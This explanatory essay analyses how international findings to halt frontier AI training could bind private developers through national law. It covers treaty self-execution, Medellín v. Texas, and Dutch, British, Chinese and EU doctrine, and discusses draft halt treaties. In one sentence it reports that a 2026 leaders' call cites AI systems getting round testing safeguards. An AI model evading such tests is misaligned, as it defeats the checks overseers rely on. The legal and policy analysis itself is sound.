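# How domestic law could bind private AI developers to international halt findings

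## What is an international AI halt finding, and why would it not bind a company by itself?

A halt finding is a formal determination by an international body that specified AI training must stop until further notice. No body has the power to make one today. The idea comes from proposals for treaties on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A small number of private companies build these models, and they train each one in a run, a continuous computation that often lasts months. Several proposals would have an international or shared body monitor the largest runs and declare when one had become too dangerous to continue.

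That declaration would be addressed to governments. The developer, the private company that trains the model, would ordinarily have no duty to obey it. A developer does have to obey a halt order, which is an order under national law that requires a named developer, or a class of developers, to suspend training. Constitutional and administrative law determine how a government can turn the finding into an order. Governments have had to solve the same problem for UN sanctions, ozone-depleting chemicals, aircraft safety and epidemics, and not always in the same way.

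In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Their text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards. Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that sets principles and institutions, and a new body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "too late" for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. On 24 November Euronews reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted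 states to agree a global framework for AI risks within twelve months (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

Almost none of the existing international arrangements on AI have legal force. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November, is a diplomatic statement. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, both dating from August 2025, are meant to assess evidence and build agreement, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one binding international text on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. The convention sets out principles for each party to implement in its own law, and it lets parties choose how to treat the private sector.

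### From finding to penalty

A treaty is an agreement between states, and its duties fall on the states that join it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for treaties, a state must perform its treaties in good faith (Article 26) and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27), but neither rule applies to companies.

A halt therefore reaches a developer in several steps. The international body makes a finding, and the treaty obliges each member state to act on it. A national legal act, perhaps a statute passed years earlier or a regulation issued that same week, authorizes an official to carry this out. The official then issues a halt order to the developer. A penalty (a fine, prosecution or contempt of court) backs the order, which would otherwise be little more than advice.

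If the national legislature never passes the statute, the state is in breach and other governments may protest or retaliate against it, but the developer can lawfully continue training. Even the state's own obligation may be weak. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that signatories cannot physically stop one another's AI development, and concludes that a great power would comply mainly to avoid damage to its reputation. The paper also mentions a more favourable design, in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a run by withholding them. Such a halt would need no domestic legal step on the day, but national law would still have had to make companies accept the locks beforehand.

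A halt finding may also fail to bind states. Depending on the treaty behind it, it could be a binding decision, which member states must carry out, or a recommendation, which they may ignore without breaking any rule. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, for example, states agree to carry out Security Council decisions, while General Assembly resolutions on the same subject are mostly recommendations.

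Whether a halt finding is binding under international law does not determine whether it binds companies. A legislature can give a non-binding recommendation domestic legal force by providing that once the international body recommends a halt, training above a certain size becomes an offence. Even a fully binding decision does not bind a developer in a country that has no law to carry it out.

How much national law is needed to bind a company depends partly on the country. Lawyers call a legal system monist if its courts apply treaties directly as part of the law, and dualist if a treaty has no domestic effect until the legislature enacts it. The Netherlands is the usual monist example. Its constitution gives force to treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions once the government has published them, if their content can bind everyone. Britain is the usual dualist example.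 Ministers can ratify a treaty, but only Parliament can turn it into law for companies. The United States falls between the two, because its courts apply some treaties, called self-executing, without further legislation, but not others.

The labels "monist" and "dualist" are less informative than they seem. The Dutch condition about content is hard to meet, since a clause under which "each Party shall prohibit" something is an instruction to a government. Even in the most receptive monist system, a judge would probably find that the clause contains no obligation a company could violate.

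### Four routes into national law

There are four main ways for an international decision to end up as something a company must obey.

- Direct application by courts: a judge treats the international rule itself as law. In the United States, a passenger whose suitcase disappears can sue the airline under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on air travel.
- Automatic incorporation: a national rule, made in advance, turns an international decision into domestic law at the moment the body takes it. When the Security Council adds a name to certain sanctions lists, British banks must freeze that person's money without waiting for a minister.
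- Duty to act: a statute obliges a national authority to issue a rule or order once the decision exists. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals if the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, adopt a faster schedule.
- Discretionary power: a statute permits an authority to act, and the international decision is one possible ground for doing so. After the World Health Organization declares an emergency, a health minister may restrict travel, or may leave things as they are.

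A single word in a law, "shall" or "may", can determine whether an official has a duty to act or a discretionary power. An official who ignores a duty is breaking the law, and somebody may be able to get a judge to say so, whereas declining to use a discretionary power is usually lawful.

### What a halt finding might look like

The fullest text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft agreement article by article. It sorts training runs by computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer needs no permission for a run below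 10²² FLOP. If a run is between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report it in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing. The draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

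Under Article IV, if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the draft's proposed agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can order a pause to a training run, or to a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Such an order would be a halt finding. The United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions, so in practice a halt finding would stand only if neither objected. Where waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general could also lower the compute thresholds immediately for thirty days, so a run that was legal when it began could become illegal before it finished.

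Article IV does not specify whether the pause order goes to the government or the company. The duties around it all fall on states. Each party must "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits, and a party that discovers a run over the limit must report it and halt it. Article IX requires each party to give a domestic agency the means to punish forbidden research into algorithms and chips, and to pass any statutes needed to do so, but Article IV has no matching clause for forbidden training runs. Scher and colleagues evidently expect national legislation to fill the gap. They cite the ozone amendments to the Clean Air Act and the US statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for restricting private industry.

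Two of their suggestions would reach people inside a company more directly. A footnote raises the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. International criminal law is one of the few areas where treaties put duties on individuals, but the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over corporations. Article XII would let other parties sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort. An airstrike would stop a developer without placing it under any legal duty.

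A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which disclaims any expertise in international law, keeps the same ceilings and pause power but puts the agency under a council of fifteen states. Five of them would be the permanent members of the Security Council, and the council would decide most things by majority. Under the two-country veto, neither Washington nor Beijing would ever have to enforce a halt it opposed. Under majority voting, a government could be outvoted and then have to shut down its own company's run, so it would matter a good deal whether national law gave that government a choice.

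*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a milder arrangement, a conditional treaty with no fixed ceiling. A training run that crossed a compute threshold would trigger audits. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, would set the threshold and examine the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. If they find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused".

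The two proposals would therefore give national authorities different things to enforce. A compute ceiling is a number, and a run is over it or under it. A finding of unacceptable risk is a judgement resting on tests, and Scholefield and colleagues are frank that the science of such tests is immature: a model that passes a test for a dangerous capability is not necessarily dangerous. A developer with money at stake would contest a finding like that, and would have material to do it with. (MIRI's pause power has the same weakness, since "worrisome" is a judgement too.)

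The conditional treaty is also ambiguous about who would pause development. Its abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its list of provisions makes states ultimately responsible for enforcement. If the institutes held that authority and national law recognised it, a single document could serve as both the finding and the halt order. If enforcement is left to states, the whole chain from finding to halt order is still needed.

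Neither agreement is in force. Both are researchers' proposals, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

### A run at 60 percent

Suppose a treaty of one kind or the other exists, and an international body issues a halt finding when a developer is 60% of the way through a $1 billion training run. To keep the law simple, suppose also that the company, its staff and its data centre are all in one country, which has joined the treaty. If the full run takes five months and spending is even, the developer has spent $600 million and has two months left.

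A run of this size fits the conditional treaty better than MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 and would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a billion dollars buys roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, or several times less after paying for power and salaries. Either way, the run is hundreds of times over MIRI's ceiling and could have started lawfully only under one of the draft's special exemptions for activities such as medical technology.

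What a developer must do after a halt finding depends on how domestic law gives the finding effect. Under automatic incorporation, the developer may be breaking the law as soon as the finding is issued, possibly before anyone at the company has read it. If a statute requires an official to act on the finding, training can continue until the official signs an order, and any dispute is likely to be over how long the official may take and whether anyone can sue to speed up the order. If the statute gives a minister discretion, the minister decides whether to act after hearing from the company. If direct application is the only route, someone has to bring a case, and a judge has to decide whether a finding addressed to governments is law for a private firm.

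If the procedure takes more than two months, the developer will have finished training before the halt order arrives, and an order to suspend training will then achieve very little. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train the next one. Controlling how people run it would take a different order, and quite possibly a different statute.

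## Does an international finding bind a company in United States courts?

An international finding almost certainly does not bind a company in United States courts unless Congress has passed a statute making it binding, or the treaty has unusually direct wording and the Senate approved it on the understanding that it would apply without a statute. The text of the Constitution seems to require less, because the Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to them without mentioning a further statute.

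In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court relied on the Supremacy Clause to enforce a treaty against a private debtor, although Congress had passed no statute to carry out the treaty's promise to creditors. A Virginian who owed a British creditor had paid part of the debt into a state fund during the Revolutionary War, as a Virginia law provided. The Court held that he still owed that part to the creditor because the 1783 peace treaty promised creditors on both sides that they could recover their debts.

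### One Florida treaty, read twice

The limit on this principle comes from *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a U.S. Supreme Court case about land east of the Mississippi. The claimants relied on a Spanish grant from 1804 and on the 1819 treaty by which Spain ceded Florida. Under Article 8 of that treaty, Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the Court, decided that these words were a promise of future legislation. Congress had not legislated for this land, so the claimants lost.

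Marshall's general rule is still the starting point. A court must treat a treaty like a statute whenever it "operates of itself", without further legislation. If a party only "engages to perform a particular act", the legislature must perform that act before courts can apply the treaty. Marshall wrote that the article would have acted directly on the grants if it had declared that they "are hereby confirmed".

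Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same article again in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), which concerned Juan Percheman's claim to 2,000 acres in East Florida. This time the justices had the equally authentic Spanish text, which said the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Because of that one different verb, they now held that the article confirmed the grants "by force of the instrument itself", which made it self-executing rather than a promise to legislate.

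Even a self-executing treaty provision does not necessarily give anyone the right to sue to enforce it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, treats the right to sue as a separate question, and courts usually presume that treaties do not give private parties that right. A citizen alarmed by a training run might therefore be unable to sue even under a self-executing halt treaty. The federal government probably could sue, since the Supreme Court accepted in *Sanitary District of Chicago v. United States* (1925) that the Attorney General could sue to carry out treaty obligations without a statute authorizing the suit.

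### Medellín v. Texas

The modern law comes from a death-penalty case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for his part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police had never told him that he could have the Mexican consulate notified of his detention, a right under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. The Texas courts ruled that his lawyers had raised this too late.

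Mexico took the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between countries. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes under the convention by joining its Optional Protocol. In the *Avena* judgment of March 2004, the ICJ found that the United States had violated the convention in the cases of 51 named Mexican nationals, including Medellín. It required the United States to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, regardless of state rules against late claims, but let it choose the means.

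In February 2005 President George W. Bush told his attorney general in a memorandum that the country would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his administration withdrew from the Optional Protocol. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was federal law it had to follow, and the Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for five justices, and John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result.

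Everyone in the case accepted that *Avena* bound the United States internationally, but they disagreed over whether it bound Texas judges. Roberts looked for the answer in the treaties. The Optional Protocol gave the ICJ jurisdiction but did not specify the effect of its rulings. The duty to obey came from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. Roberts read those words as a commitment to future action by the political branches, and noted that the article did not use "shall" or "must".

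Article 94 also lets the winning state seek a remedy from the Security Council. Roberts reasoned that because the United States has a veto there, the President and Senate of 1945 had kept the option of not complying, and that automatic enforcement by judges would have removed it. The ICJ's statute also supported him, because only states can be parties before that court and its decisions bind only the parties. Medellín's side could not name a single country whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

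Much of this reasoning would apply to AI. MIRI's draft agreement places its duties on governments, and the last resort against a state that cheats is to sabotage or destroy its hardware. A judge following Roberts could take such remedies as evidence that nobody expected courts to enforce the agreement. Roberts accepted, however, that some treaties could give a tribunal's judgments domestic force, and held only that these three treaties did not.

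Stevens thought the case closer than that. He placed "undertakes to comply" between two kinds of wording found in other treaties. In the International Plant Protection Convention, governments undertake to adopt "legislative, technical and administrative measures", which plainly calls for more law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has never ratified, each party must enforce the decisions of a seabed disputes chamber as it would those of its own highest court. Stevens read Article 94 as a promise of further steps, but he urged Texas to comply anyway, which he thought would burden the state little. He noted that Oklahoma had already complied when its governor commuted the death sentence of Osbaldo Torres, another of the prisoners in *Avena*.

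Stephen Breyer dissented, joined by David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He argued that a treaty's silence about self-execution "proves nothing at all", because countries differ over whether a treaty needs legislation, and negotiators therefore have little reason to agree on how each country should carry it out. He listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, and found only two that reached the opposite conclusion, one of them *Foster*.

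Breyer proposed asking practical questions instead of searching for explicit wording. Does the provision concern ordinary private rights, such as owning property or conducting a business, or does it concern war and peace? Are its standards definite enough for a judge to apply? Would enforcement require a new kind of lawsuit, or bring the courts into conflict with Congress or the President? In this case, judges would have to decide whether a police failure had harmed a criminal defendant, which they do routinely, and the President wanted them to do it.

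Mexico went back to the ICJ, which in July 2008 ordered the United States to prevent Medellín's execution while it considered Mexico's request. Texas executed him on 5 August, after the Supreme Court refused a stay by five votes to four. The majority noted that a bill to implement *Avena* had been introduced but had not advanced. In January 2009 the ICJ ruled that the execution had breached its order. In July 2011 Texas executed Humberto Leal García, another of the 51 Mexican nationals covered by *Avena*, after the Supreme Court again refused a stay by five votes to four. Another bill was then pending in the Senate. Two presidents had supported complying with *Avena*, but seven years after the judgment Congress had still not passed a statute that Texas courts could apply.

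### Why the President could not supply the missing law

In an emergency, a president might want to act on a halt finding the same day, without waiting for Congress. Bush's memorandum attempted something similar, and Roberts judged it by a test from a Korean War case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, facing a strike by the United Steelworkers, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills, as the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* recounts. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to do so.

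Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* sorted presidential acts into three categories, and courts have used them ever since:

- Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's power is then at its greatest.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where long silence from Congress may help the President.
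- The act goes against what Congress has expressed or implied. Here the President's power is "at its lowest ebb".

The Bush administration claimed the first category, arguing that a treaty that creates an obligation also authorizes the President to carry it out. Roberts put the memorandum in the third. He reasoned that the Senate approves a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will not be domestic law, so a president who makes it domestic law by decree acts against that understanding. The President cannot make such an obligation domestic law alone; either Congress must pass a statute, or the President must negotiate a self-executing treaty and win the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

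Breyer would have placed the memorandum in the twilight zone and left its validity undecided, and Roberts confined his holding to the facts before him. Still, a president who ordered a developer to stop training based only on a non-self-executing treaty would have a weak case. The memorandum failed because it relied on the same kind of treaty, and the order would target private industry, as the steel seizure did in 1952.

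*Medellín* leaves other ways to comply. After the ICJ drew a maritime boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine in 1984, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration issued a regulation that followed that boundary. An agency with statutory power over AI developers could likewise act on a halt finding if the statute authorized the action.

A president's lawyers would also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which private companies did lose legal rights because of an agreement the Senate never voted on. In the deal to free the American hostages in Tehran, the United States and Iran agreed to send their nationals' claims to an international tribunal. Presidential orders canceled court-ordered holds on Iranian assets in the United States, directed the transfer of those assets to Iran, and suspended claims in American courts. Dames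 & Moore, an engineering firm seeking about $3.4 million for work on a planned Iranian nuclear plant, lost its hold on Iranian assets and had to take its claim to the tribunal.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the orders. An emergency-powers statute authorized those dealing with the assets. No statute specifically authorized the suspension of claims, but the Court found it "crucial" that Congress had implicitly approved the settlement of claims by executive agreement, which the President makes without a Senate vote. Presidents had been settling such claims for some two centuries.

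Roberts refused to extend this to Texas criminal procedure. The precedent, he wrote, covers agreements that settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or nationals, and past practice "does not, by itself, create power". A halt order is also far from that tradition. It would forbid a company to carry on an otherwise lawful business, whereas suspending a lawsuit takes away one means of collecting a debt. Presidents have no comparable history of issuing such orders at the request of an international body.

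### Is there now a presumption against self-execution?

A presumption would matter most for treaties that do not specify their domestic effect, as most do not. Several lines in Roberts's opinion suggest one. He wrote that if the executive wants a treaty to have domestic force, it can ensure that the text contains "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability". Breyer said this amounted to a clear-statement rule, and objected that the majority had not identified one ratified American treaty that would satisfy it.

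Sloss (2012) makes the critics' case most fully, separating two questions that courts tend to treat as one. The first is what the treaty obliges the United States to do, a matter of international law that the text usually settles. The second is which part of the American government has to do it, a matter of domestic law that the text almost never addresses. A judge who searches the treaty for the drafters' intention on the second question will usually find nothing and, under a presumption against self-execution, will therefore treat the treaty as non-self-executing. Others object to the whole distinction between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties. Paust's *Self-Executing Treaties* (1988), written two decades before *Medellín*, called it a judicial invention that contradicts the Supremacy Clause.

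Roberts's replies to Breyer also answer part of this argument. He argued that senators vote on a treaty's text, and that they could not know what their vote meant if judges could decide years later, factor by factor, which treaties were enforceable. He denied requiring "talismanic words" and pointed to old commercial treaties whose ordinary language the Court had found sufficient. For example, the Court had held that inheritance rights under an 1881 treaty with Serbia prevailed over Oregon law.

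The case for a formal presumption that treaties are not self-executing is weak, judging by the justices' votes. Stevens and the three dissenters all wrote that the Court's precedents do not support one, and the other five justices never expressly announced one. In *Medellín v. Texas*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, McGuinness (2008) found an apparent presumption against enforcing ICJ decisions automatically but was less sure about treaties in general. She noted that some commentators saw the ruling mainly as a rejection of the view that treaties are presumptively self-executing. The American Law Institute found no general presumption in either direction in its 2018 restatement of foreign relations law, a summary that judges often consult.

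Sloss seems right that treaty texts rarely specify whether they are self-executing, but the Senate can specify this itself. In 1992 it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights with a declaration that the main articles were not self-executing, and since *Medellín* it has usually attached a declaration on the question. Senators would probably insist on one for a treaty as contentious as an AI halt agreement, and the courts would follow it.

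### Two invented clauses

Suppose first that a halt treaty says that after a halt finding, "each Party shall ensure that developers halt". This clause contains the word "shall", which Roberts found lacking in Article 94, but so did the English text that defeated the claimants in *Foster*. The difficulty is that the clause is addressed to a Party, which is a state, and a state that ensures developers halt is performing what Marshall called "a particular act".

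Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is much like this clause. It requires each state to prohibit people under its jurisdiction from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, including by "enacting penal legislation". In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court described the convention as creating obligations only for states until Congress implements it. An American developer could therefore accept the first clause in full and still lawfully keep training.

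If the clause instead said "no person shall continue training" after a halt finding, it would apply to companies directly, without anyone having to act first. That is much closer to Marshall's "hereby confirmed". If the Senate approved it with a declaration that it was self-executing, the government could reasonably ask a federal judge for an injunction, and a developer that defied the injunction would risk contempt of court.

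Without such a declaration, the outcome is harder to predict. A developer would argue that Britain and other parties could not apply the clause without legislation, so its wording proves little about its effect in the United States. The developer would also argue that the treaty is separate from the finding. The Senate might approve the rule in 2028, but the finding that triggers it might come in 2031 from a body applying its own tests. Roberts insisted on this difference between a treaty and a judgment made under it, and in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) a federal appeals court had already refused to enforce later decisions by the parties to the ozone treaty as law. A further question, about delegation, is whether the Constitution would let an outside body trigger the rule at all.

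Breyer's approach might not help the government much either. A "no person" clause makes clear whom it binds, but a judge would need a definition of "training" before applying it to, for example, a company that was only fine-tuning an older model. Breyer also expected some international judgments to be too politically sensitive for automatic enforcement, such as those about the handling of nuclear material. A finding that an AI system threatens international security seems closer to that example than to an inheritance dispute.

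No one could be imprisoned for violating either clause. Since *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), federal courts have had no power to punish conduct that Congress has not made a crime. Congress must define the offence, fix the punishment and give a court jurisdiction. The words "No person shall continue training" at most define the offence. American lawyers have also generally assumed that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by its own force, even if it specifies a penalty, because the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on that assumption, and a prosecutor would be unwise to test it on a halted developer. A developer that disobeyed a judge's order to halt could be punished for contempt, but existing statutes already provide for that.

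### What Congress has done with other international rulings

When Congress does legislate, it can give an international ruling a great deal of force or almost none. It gave a great deal to arbitration awards from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that hears foreign investors' claims against governments. Under 22 U.S.C. 1650a, federal courts must enforce the "pecuniary obligations" in an ICSID award as if it were the final judgment of a state court, and no official has to approve the award first. Roberts quoted the statute to show that Congress "knows how to accord domestic effect to international obligations" when it wants to.

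The word "pecuniary" limits the ICSID statute as a model, because the statute covers sums of money and a halt finding would require someone to stop doing something. American courts are generally wary of foreign orders of that kind. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Medellín* that such orders "are not generally entitled to enforcement" even against private parties. Congress would have to tell the courts explicitly to enforce an international body's prohibition, not simply add halt findings to the ICSID statute's list.

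Rulings of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have almost no force of their own. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it provided in 19 U.S.C. 3512 that federal statutes prevail over any conflicting part of them. Under the same section, only the United States may base a lawsuit or a defence on the agreements, or challenge a government agency's action or inaction as inconsistent with them. An exporter whose government wins a WTO case against American duties therefore cannot use the ruling to sue for a refund.

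Another section, 19 U.S.C. 3538, applies when the WTO rules against certain American import duties, such as those on goods sold at unfairly low prices. The US Trade Representative, the President's chief trade negotiator, may ask the responsible agency for a new determination consistent with the ruling, and the agency must then produce one. After consulting Congress, the Trade Representative "may" direct the agency to put all or part of that determination into effect, but does not have to, so the ruling may leave the duty unchanged.

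Under the ICSID pattern, the government could ask a court to enforce a halt finding against an AI developer, and the developer would have little room to argue that the finding was mistaken. Under the WTO pattern, the developer would not have to comply until an American official chose to act, and a member of the public could not sue to force the official to do so. Stevens suggested an intermediate approach for ICJ judgments, in which Congress could make them enforceable after a waiting period during which the political branches might intervene. He based it on a fisheries statute with a 120-day wait.

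Copying the timetables as well would be a mistake. After a WTO ruling, the Commerce Department has up to 180 days from the Trade Representative's request to produce its new determination. A developer with two months of training left would finish within both that period and Stevens's 120 days.

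## When do courts outside the United States apply international decisions directly?

Courts outside the United States sometimes apply an international decision without waiting for a statute, but they seldom use such a decision to impose a duty on a private company. The Dutch constitution provides for direct application, and EU law allows it under strict conditions. British courts refuse, and Chinese courts generally look for a specific law that requires it. In most of the successful cases, a private party relied on an international rule against a public authority, whereas a halt finding would have to be enforced against a private developer.

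### Three national answers

Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, published treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions can bind everyone. Article 94 requires courts to set aside any Dutch statute that conflicts with them. Because these articles cover decisions as well as treaties, a halt finding would have a stronger legal basis in the Netherlands than in most countries.

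The Dutch Supreme Court read the articles broadly in 2014. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires each party to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. Dutch law banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones without staff, and an association of non-smokers sued the state. The convention lets governments choose their measures, but the court held that it defined the required result precisely enough for courts to apply it directly, and refused to apply the exemption.

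The café owners then had to obey the smoking ban, but the ban came from Dutch law. Without it, the judges would have had nothing in the convention to enforce against them. A halt finding could similarly bind a Dutch developer without new legislation if it removed an exemption from an existing restriction. It might also bind the developer if the treaty placed the duty to stop on developers themselves. A claimant could then seek an injunction in summary proceedings, which Dutch courts can decide within weeks. Prosecutors could not have the developer punished, because Article 16 of the constitution allows punishment only for conduct that was already an offence.

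In Britain a halt finding could not bind a developer without a statute. The leading case concerns the International Tin Council, a treaty organisation that propped up the price of tin until it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds to brokers and banks. The creditors sued its member governments. In *JH Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* (1989) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims. Lord Oliver said that ministers cannot use a treaty to give people rights, or take rights away, without Parliament.

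The UK Supreme Court relied on the same principle in *Miller* (2017). By eight votes to three, it held that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the EU, because leaving would change domestic law. However, Parliament could pass a statute this year that gives ministers power to enforce findings an international body makes ten years from now.

China's constitution has no general rule on the domestic force of treaties, so their force depends on the law in question. Under the Civil Procedure Law, a treaty prevails over that law's conflicting provisions unless China has made a reservation. In 2002, the Supreme People's Court decided that judges in trade disputes with the government should apply Chinese law and, where a provision has more than one reasonable meaning, choose the one that fits China's treaties. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires organisations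 and individuals to comply with binding Security Council sanctions once the foreign ministry has issued a notice, but it has no equivalent clause for AI. A Chinese court would therefore be unlikely to enforce a halt finding without new legislation, though regulators might use existing administrative powers to stop the developer anyway.

### How treaties enter EU law

EU law is closer to the Dutch model than to the British one. Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, makes the agreements that the EU concludes binding on its institutions and its member states. Such agreements need no implementing statute to become part of EU law. They also prevail over ordinary EU legislation, as the European Court of Justice (2011), the EU's highest court, confirmed when American airlines challenged the extension of the EU's carbon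 market to aviation. (They do not prevail over fundamental rights, a limit that the Court's *Kadi* judgment on UN sanctions made famous.)

An agreement can bind the EU and still be of no use to a private party in court. A rule that a private party can rely on before a judge has direct effect. In the airline case the Court set three conditions for testing EU legislation against a treaty:

- The treaty must bind the EU.
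- The treaty's "nature and the broad logic" must not rule out such a review.
- The provision must be unconditional and sufficiently precise, meaning that it contains a clear obligation that does not depend on any later measure.

The airlines relied on several treaties. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation did not bind the EU, because only the member states had joined it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did bind the EU, but the Court found its provisions too conditional and imprecise, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The Open Skies Agreement with the United States contained rules designed to apply directly to airlines, but only one article and one sentence of another qualified for direct application, according to vLex's summary of *Air Transport Association of America and Others v Secretary of State*. The airlines then lost on the substance.

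In the Chicago ruling, the Court held that a treaty joined by member states but not by the EU binds the EU only if the EU has taken over all the powers the treaty covers. EU legislation on part of the subject is not enough. This could matter a good deal for AI, because member states keep responsibility for national security, and some might insist on joining a halt treaty themselves while leaving the EU out. The EU AI Act would probably not be enough to bind the EU to such a treaty. A developer's position would then depend on the constitution of the country where it trains its models.

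If the EU did join, a decision by the treaty's governing body could have direct effect, like the treaty itself. In *Sevince* (1990), a Turkish worker relied on decisions of the council that runs the EU's association agreement with Turkey. The Court held that those decisions were part of EU law and that some of their provisions had direct effect. It added that authorities might be unable to apply unpublished decisions against a private person, although private persons could still invoke them against the authorities. Authorities might likewise be unable to apply a secret halt finding against a private developer.

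The closest thing to a halt case concerns the Étang de Berre, a lagoon near Marseille. Fishermen asked a French judge to stop the electricity company EDF from discharging water into it from a hydroelectric plant. They relied on a provision requiring official authorisation for such discharges, in a protocol to a treaty on Mediterranean pollution. According to InforMEA, the Court held in 2004 that the provision had direct effect and that any interested party could rely on it in a national court.

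A treaty rule could therefore support a claim to stop an industrial operation, but EDF was then state-owned. It is less certain whether a treaty can by itself impose duties on an ordinary private company. The Court came closer in *Kolpak* (2003), when it let a Slovak handball player rely on an association agreement to challenge the rules of Germany's handball federation, a private body. But a federation's rules apply to a whole sport, so they look more like public regulation than one firm's training run does.

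### Apples, textiles and bananas

A halt agreement could meet the requirements about membership and precision, and courts might still not apply it directly because of its general character. World trade law has met this obstacle in a line of cases beginning with *International Fruit Company* (1972). A Dutch marketing board had refused several companies import certificates for apples under EU restrictions, and the companies argued that the restrictions breached the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. The Court accepted that GATT bound the EU but held that private parties could not rely on it. It considered GATT too flexible because the agreement rested on negotiation and let governments depart from their obligations when they met difficulties.

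Jeney notes in the *ELTE Law Journal* that the Court at the time would review EU legislation against a treaty only if the treaty had direct effect, and that it later moved away from this position. The Court was also more willing to give direct effect to other trade agreements. In *Kupferberg* (1982) it held that an importer of Portuguese port could rely on a tax clause in the EU's free trade agreement with Portugal. The judges did not think reciprocity was lacking merely because the two sides' courts might treat the agreement differently.

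The WTO, created in 1995, brought firmer rulings and deadlines, which opened the GATT precedent to challenge. Portugal asked the European Court of Justice to annul the EU's approval of textile deals with India and Pakistan, arguing that they breached WTO rules, and lost. The Court's judgment in *Portugal v Council* (1999) remains the fullest statement of why WTO law generally has no direct effect.

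The judges relied partly on the fact that WTO law leaves room for negotiation. A government that loses a WTO case is supposed to withdraw the offending measure, but if it misses the deadline it can negotiate temporary compensation with the winner. A court that refused to apply the measure would take that option away. The judges also relied on reciprocity. Some of the EU's most important trading partners did not let their own courts review domestic law against WTO rules, as the American statute of 1994 illustrates. If European courts carried out such review, EU institutions would lose room for manoeuvre that their counterparts kept.

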